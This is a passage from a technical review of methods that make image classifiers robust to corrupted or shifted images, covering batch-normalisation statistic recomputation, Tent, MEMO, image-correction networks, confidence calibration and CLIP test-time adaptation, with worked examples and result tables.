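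Those 25 passes cover about 130,000 photographs and ran on two graphics processors, so a small laboratory could afford the method. The tests use only distorted images, so they don't show whether the method reduces accuracy on clean ones. The student also kept its lead when the distortion was stronger than in training. However, each type of distortion needs its own student, so the method suits a camera with a known fault better than one with unpredictable faults.

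*AR2* (2025) has the same limitation. It repairs an already trained convolutional network for one corruption at a time, partly by aligning the network's attention to different parts of the image. On CIFAR-100-C, its mean corruption error (mCE) was 48.7, compared with 69.2 for the same procedure with fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning alone worked much better in Vasiljevic and colleagues' experiments with blur, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of aligning attention.

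CLIP's users often apply it to classes it was never fine-tuned on, so they need it to keep its general abilities. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) fine-tunes a large CLIP transformer on 20,000 ImageNet photographs so that altered images get features close to those of the originals. A second term in the loss preserves the model's usefulness on unaltered images, and its accuracy on them hardly changed. Without that term, the features still became more stable but accuracy fell. The main experiment used JPEG compression, which affects classifiers much less than blur does, so it gives little evidence of how well the approach would work for larger changes.

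## Adapting a model to shifted images at test time

AugMix and DeepAugment prepare a network for unseen shifts. Test-time adaptation instead uses the shifted images to correct the network once they arrive. The images have no labels, but they show how the network's features have changed.

Users who adapt a model at test time may be unable to use its original training images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that a company may distribute a model's weights but keep the data private, and that processing a million training images again may take too much computation. They therefore assume that the user has only the weights and a stream of new images, without the labels that fine-tuning would need.

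### Recomputing the feature statistics

The means and standard deviations that batch normalisation stores during training may not fit blurred images. The table applies the earlier example to four images. The feature has a stored mean and standard deviation of 2, and blur halves its responses. The table omits the learned scale and offset.

| Images | Statistics | Responses | Normalised | After ReLU |
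|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Stored | 0, 0, 4, 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Blurred | Stored | 0, 0, 2, 2 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blurred | Recomputed | 0, 0, 2, 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Normalizing with the stored statistics makes the feature disappear. The blurred responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalizing with those values instead restores the original output exactly. The recovery is exact only because the blur weakened every response by the same factor. If it had reduced one 4 to 2 and the other to 0.5, no choice of mean and standard deviation would make them equal again.

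A handful of images gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the new values with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_new

σ² = N/(N + n) · σ²_stored + n/(N + n) · σ²_new

Here n is the number of test images, and N is the number of images the stored values count as. With N = 16 and eight blurred images like those in the table, the blended mean is 1.67 and the blended variance is 3. A response of 2 then becomes 0.19, which passes through the ReLU unchanged but is still far below 1.

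On ImageNet-C, the correction lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 71.4 with one test image, to 65.0 with eight, and to 62.2 with all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. Top-1 accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent with the full set. Most of the gain came within the first 32 images. With very few images, the weighting of the stored statistics against those of the test images matters. When the stored statistics and those of a single test image counted equally, the mCE rose to 117.8, worse than AlexNet's.

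The method improved all 25 networks that Schneider and colleagues took from PyTorch's library, typically by about 10 points. It also lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4, so it still helped after varied training. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports a similar improvement from the same technique.

The table gives the unmodified ResNet-50's error rates for each family of corruption in ImageNet-C.

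| Corruption | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3 | 58.4 | 14.9 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 55.7 | 9.2 |
| Weather | 53.9 | 43.8 | 10.0 |
| Digital | 54.4 | 41.5 | 12.8 |

Accuracy improved the least on blurred images. Blur had added 41 points to the network's clean error, and new statistics removed only 22 per cent of that increase. Lost detail can't fully explain the small improvement, since fine-tuning a VGG-16 on blurred images recovered most of the accuracy it had lost under a heavy disk blur.

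Large-scale pre-training can make the correction unnecessary. New batch-normalization statistics lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet by 9.9 points. They lowered it by only 0.1 for the same design pre-trained on Instagram pictures, and raised it by 1.6 for a larger Instagram model. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) also found mixed results with pre-training, and weaker results on natural shifts than on synthetic corruptions.

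### Why new statistics should not correct orientation

For each feature, normalisation replaces a response x with ax + b, where a is positive and both a and b are the same at every position in every image of the batch. Normalisation can therefore scale or shift all of a feature's responses together, but it cannot change their order. This makes it suited to blur, which weakens many responses, and to tinted light, which can raise or lower a filter's output across the whole picture.

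A hue shift is harder to correct. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of reddish, greenish and bluish pixels, and a filter computes red minus green. Its responses are 150, −150 and 0. After a hue shift of 120 degrees, the same pixels give −150, 0 and 150. The mean and variance are unchanged, so recomputing them doesn't correct the responses, which are now wrong for every pixel.

Rotation causes the same problem. A filter for vertical edges gives zero on a horizontal edge, and rescaling that zero doesn't recover the edge. Other filters may respond to it, but the later layers receive the parts of an object in an arrangement they were not trained on. New statistics should therefore recover little of the 26 points that ResNet-50 loses on sideways photographs. This is an inference from how the method works, since Schneider and colleagues did not test rotation. New statistics might help slightly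 more with diagonal rotations, because these also smooth the image and leave blank corners.

The closest evidence on orientation comes from ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken to show objects from new viewpoints and on new backgrounds. New normalization statistics lowered ResNet-50's error on it only from 78.2 to 76.0 per cent. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem on ObjectNet is the features the network learned, whereas on ImageNet-C the useful features are still present in the corrupted images. But ObjectNet's pictures differ from one another in many ways, and one set of statistics can't correct many different shifts, so the result is weak evidence about orientation by itself.

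### Tent

Tent also recomputes the statistics, but then adjusts the learned scale γ and offset β that follow normalisation. It does this by making the network's predictions more confident:

1. Normalise a batch of test images with the batch's own means and variances, and predict the class probabilities.
2. Measure the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the classes, and average it over the batch.
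3. Change each γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, leaving all other weights fixed.
4. Process the next batch with the new values.

Tent adapts a model by lowering the entropy of its predictions. With two classes, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues justify lowering entropy by showing that predictions with lower entropy are more often correct on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

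The scales and offsets make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the network never did better than it had without adaptation. The method needs a batch of images because a network can lower the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the class that already scores highest. With a batch, the same scales and offsets have to suit every image.

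On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 had an average error of 49.9 per cent with recomputed statistics alone and 44.0 per cent with Tent. When the network processed all the images before making its predictions, the error was 42.3 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, without adaptation, had an error of 51.7 per cent. Tent had the advantage of adapting to one corruption at a time. It needs one gradient computation per image.

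The benefit depends on the shift. When a network trained on house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, Tent lowered its error from 18.2 to 10.0 per cent. Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. It did not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2 either.

### Adapting to a single image

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts the network to one image at a time. It makes many copies of the image, augmented with AugMix, and averages the class probabilities the network predicts for them. It then takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average. The adapted network classifies the original image, and the method restores the original weights before the next one.

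Minimizing the entropy of the averaged prediction encourages agreement between copies of the image as well as confidence. If the network assigns a probability of 1 to "dog" for one copy and to "cat" for another, each prediction has an entropy of zero. Their average gives each class a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, which can be lowered only by making the two predictions more alike.

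The table compares the mean corruption error (mCE) of several methods. By default, MEMO includes the blended statistics from a single image. The last column gives results for a small vision transformer designed for robustness.

| Method | Images used together | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment + AugMix | Robust transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 76.7 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
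| Average over copies | 1 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| New statistics | 1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 48.0 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 49.8 | 40.6 |
| New statistics | 256 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Tent | 64 | 54.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |

The single-image statistics account for 5.3 of MEMO's 6.8 points of improvement on the ordinary ResNet-50, but only 1.4 of 8.8 on the transformer, where MEMO does better than the methods that use whole batches. Averaging predictions over copies of an image without adapting the network made all three models worse, although voting over slightly rotated copies had helped a ResNet-50 with small rotations.

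Tent's lead on the ordinary ResNet-50 comes largely from learning over many batches. When Zhang and colleagues reset the network after every batch of 64, Tent's mCE rose from 54.4 to 64.7.

MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies, mostly to make the copies, and 0.10 seconds with four. Single-image statistics took 0.03 seconds. MEMO changes every weight, so it does not have the mathematical limit that normalisation has with rotation. But its loss falls when the model confidently makes the same prediction for every copy, even if that prediction is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test MEMO on sideways photographs.

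### Correcting the image instead of the network

Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data*, leave the classifier unchanged. They train a second, small network to predict a rotation, a brightness factor and a contrast factor for each image. A program applies these corrections and passes the result to the original classifier. The small network learns by minimising

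L = −[M(g(x)) − M(x)]

where x is the test image, g(x) is the corrected image and M is the highest class probability, after dividing the class scores by 10. A correction that makes the classifier more confident therefore lowers the loss. Like FoCAL, which turns an image to the angle at which one class stands out most, the method assumes that a familiar-looking image gives a confident prediction.

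They tested brightness and contrast shifts with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the brightness or contrast by about 0.5 for a mild shift and about 0.25 for a severe one, with slight variation between images. They trained the small network on 70 per cent of the shifted test images, without labels, and measured accuracy on the other 30 per cent.

Fine-tuning the classifier's last layer took about 4,000 labelled images from the shifted set to match this method, and fine-tuning the whole network took about 1,000. For all the contrast changes and for darkened images, the method was about as accurate as a classifier trained on images with the same shift. It did less well on brightened images, because clipping had erased detail that no correction could restore.

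The rotation experiment used handwritten digits turned by about 30 or 60 degrees. The method again matched a classifier trained on rotated digits. Fine-tuning the whole network needed at least 5,000 labels to do as well, and fine-tuning only the last layer did worse even with all 7,000. This is direct evidence that a system that can rotate images can use unlabelled ones to correct for an unfamiliar orientation.

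The evidence does not extend to photographs. Sahoo and colleagues left out rotated CIFAR-10 images because the size of the black corners would have revealed the angle. Digits on a black background don't have this problem, and they also lose little when they are rotated back. The method suits users who know what kind of change to expect, since the small network can only undo the transformations built into it.

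### Small, one-sided and changing batches

Methods that take statistics from test images depend on which images arrive together. *DELTA* (2023) found that on CIFAR-100-C, statistics from small batches fluctuated widely and were usually inaccurate. Its remedy, batch renormalisation, combines each batch's statistics with running averages over the test batches. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) also found that this worked better than ordinary batch normalisation. According to Schneider and colleagues, a running average comes close to the full-dataset result even when images arrive one at a time.

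A large batch can still cause errors if most of its images belong to one class. Suppose a feature for fur has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and its values for dogs are around 6. Normalising with the stored statistics gives a dog a value of about 2. In a batch that contains only dogs, the new mean is about 6, so the normalised values centre on zero and no longer indicate fur. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) therefore lists balanced classes among the conditions for using batch statistics.

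Shuffling the test images solves this for a stored collection, but a live camera may show the same dog for several minutes. *NOTE* (2022), which deals with such streams, points out that the leading methods of this type took their statistics directly from the latest batch. In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) blend stored and new statistics in proportions that depend on how sensitive each layer is to domain shift. They report better robustness across a wide range of batch sizes and in several realistic settings.

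Recomputing the normalization statistics loses most of its benefit when the shift changes from image to image. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities together, it lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. If conditions change slowly, they suggest a running average that gives older images less and less weight. How quickly the weights should fall depends on the camera, since an average over too few recent images is noisy and one that reaches too far back is out of date.

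Many newer models have no batch normalisation, so they have no stored statistics to replace. Schneider and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s without it, one with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch, and one with Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes normalisation unnecessary. These networks had mCEs of 72.4 and 72.0, better than the batch-normalised version's 76.7 but much worse than its 62.2 after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption also shifts the features in these networks, but that the shift is harder to correct because it is spread through the weights. Tent's second step can still be applied to many such models, because other kinds of normalisation layer also have scales and offsets.

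### Wrong predictions that reinforce themselves

Entropy falls when a network becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. If the network gives a blurred dog a 0.6 probability of being a cat, an update that raises this to 0.9 counts as an improvement, and the network may become more likely to classify the next blurred dog as a cat. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate in this way. When Zhang and colleagues let MEMO keep adapting from one image to the next in early trials, the network tended to collapse, for example by predicting the same class with full confidence for every image.

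*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two methods, EATA and SAR. EATA updates the network only on images whose prediction entropy is below a threshold, which excludes the least certain predictions but can't exclude those that are confident and wrong. SAR looks for weights at which small changes to the weights have little effect on the entropy.

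Neither SAR nor EATA was reliably better than Tent in tests by Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*. On ImageNet-C with one corruption at a time, a ResNet-50 was 36.3 per cent accurate with Tent, 33.2 per cent with SAR and 21.0 per cent with EATA. A vision transformer was more accurate with SAR (49.0 per cent) than with Tent (40.7 per cent). The study was about confidence rather than accuracy, and other settings might change these figures.

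In the same tests, a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent was less accurate on CIFAR-100-C when the corruption changed over time (45.7 per cent) than when it stayed the same (52.7 per cent). On ImageNet-C, it was slightly more accurate when the corruption changed (37.5 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent).

### Reliable confidence during adaptation

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It groups the predictions by confidence and computes

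ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups. If a network gives every prediction a probability of 0.9 and is right 70 per cent of the time, its calibration error is 20 per cent.

Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics improves calibration on corrupted images. Lowering the entropy can undo this improvement. When Nam and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network to noisy CIFAR-10 images, the network's calibration error tripled over the stream, even though the corruption stayed the same.

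Their remedy, SICL, leaves the predictions alone and replaces the confidence. It takes the features from the first layer and makes 20 variants by randomly changing each channel's mean and standard deviation, which mostly affects the style of the image (its colours and contrast, for example) and not the objects in it. The share of variants that keep the original prediction is the first estimate of confidence. A network that has collapsed would give the same answer for any input, so SICL also scrambles the content of the features and counts how often the prediction survives:

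confidence = (share unchanged under new style) · (1 − share unchanged under scrambled content)

If the prediction survives 18 of 20 style changes and 4 of 20 content changes, the confidence is 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72.

Nam and colleagues compared SICL with four other calibration methods on ResNets and vision transformers, using five ways of adapting the network. The table gives the average calibration error in per cent for SICL and the best other method in each row.

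| Images | Corruption over time | Best other method | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Fixed | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Changing | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Fixed | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Changing | 12.4 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Fixed | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C | Changing | 10.9 | 8.4 |

The reported average reduction of 13 points compares SICL with all four alternatives, some of which did very badly. Against the best alternative in each row, the reduction is between 2.5 and 8.3 points. SICL needs no gradients or training data, but it has to run the extra variants through the network. It can show a user which predictions to distrust, but it doesn't correct them.

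### Vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that corruption moves the image features as a group away from the text features, and that details irrelevant to the class, such as a blue sky behind a dog, then make up more of the image features. Many adaptation methods use CLIP's first predictions as provisional labels, so they train on the resulting errors.

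Their method, SubTTA, first finds the r main directions in which the text features vary and the r main directions for the image features. It then adjusts the normalisation layers in CLIP's image network to minimise

L = r − ‖B_T · B_Vᵀ‖²

where the rows of B_T and B_V are the text and image directions, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. With one direction each and an angle of 60 degrees between them, L is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It falls to zero when the two sets of directions span the same space. SubTTA then discards the part of each image feature that lies outside the text directions, and applies an ordinary method such as Tent to what is left.

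The table gives the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. BATCLIP, an earlier method for CLIP, also adapts the model by grouping similar images.

| Corruption | No adaptation | Tent | BATCLIP | SubTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Defocus blur | 23.3 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 15.3 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| Motion blur | 24.4 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 30.7 |
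| Zoom blur | 22.7 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| All 15 types | 24.5 | 25.2 | 30.1 | 32.2 |

Tent halved CLIP's accuracy under Gaussian noise, where CLIP's predictions before adaptation were nearly always wrong, but raised it for all four types of blur. SubTTA raised average accuracy on these heavily blurred images from 21.4 to 27.6 per cent, which is a useful gain but still leaves most of them misclassified.

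SubTTA also depends on batch size. Its estimates of the image directions were unreliable with 16 images at a time, and accuracy fell again at 256 or more, probably because larger batches meant fewer updates. When Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIP to one image at a time, with a memory of recent features, average accuracy rose only from 24.5 to 24.7 per cent. They also reset the model before each new corruption, so the larger gains apply when the corruption stays the same, as with a camera that has a constant fault. The method needs access to the model's gradients, so it can't help a model available only through an online service.
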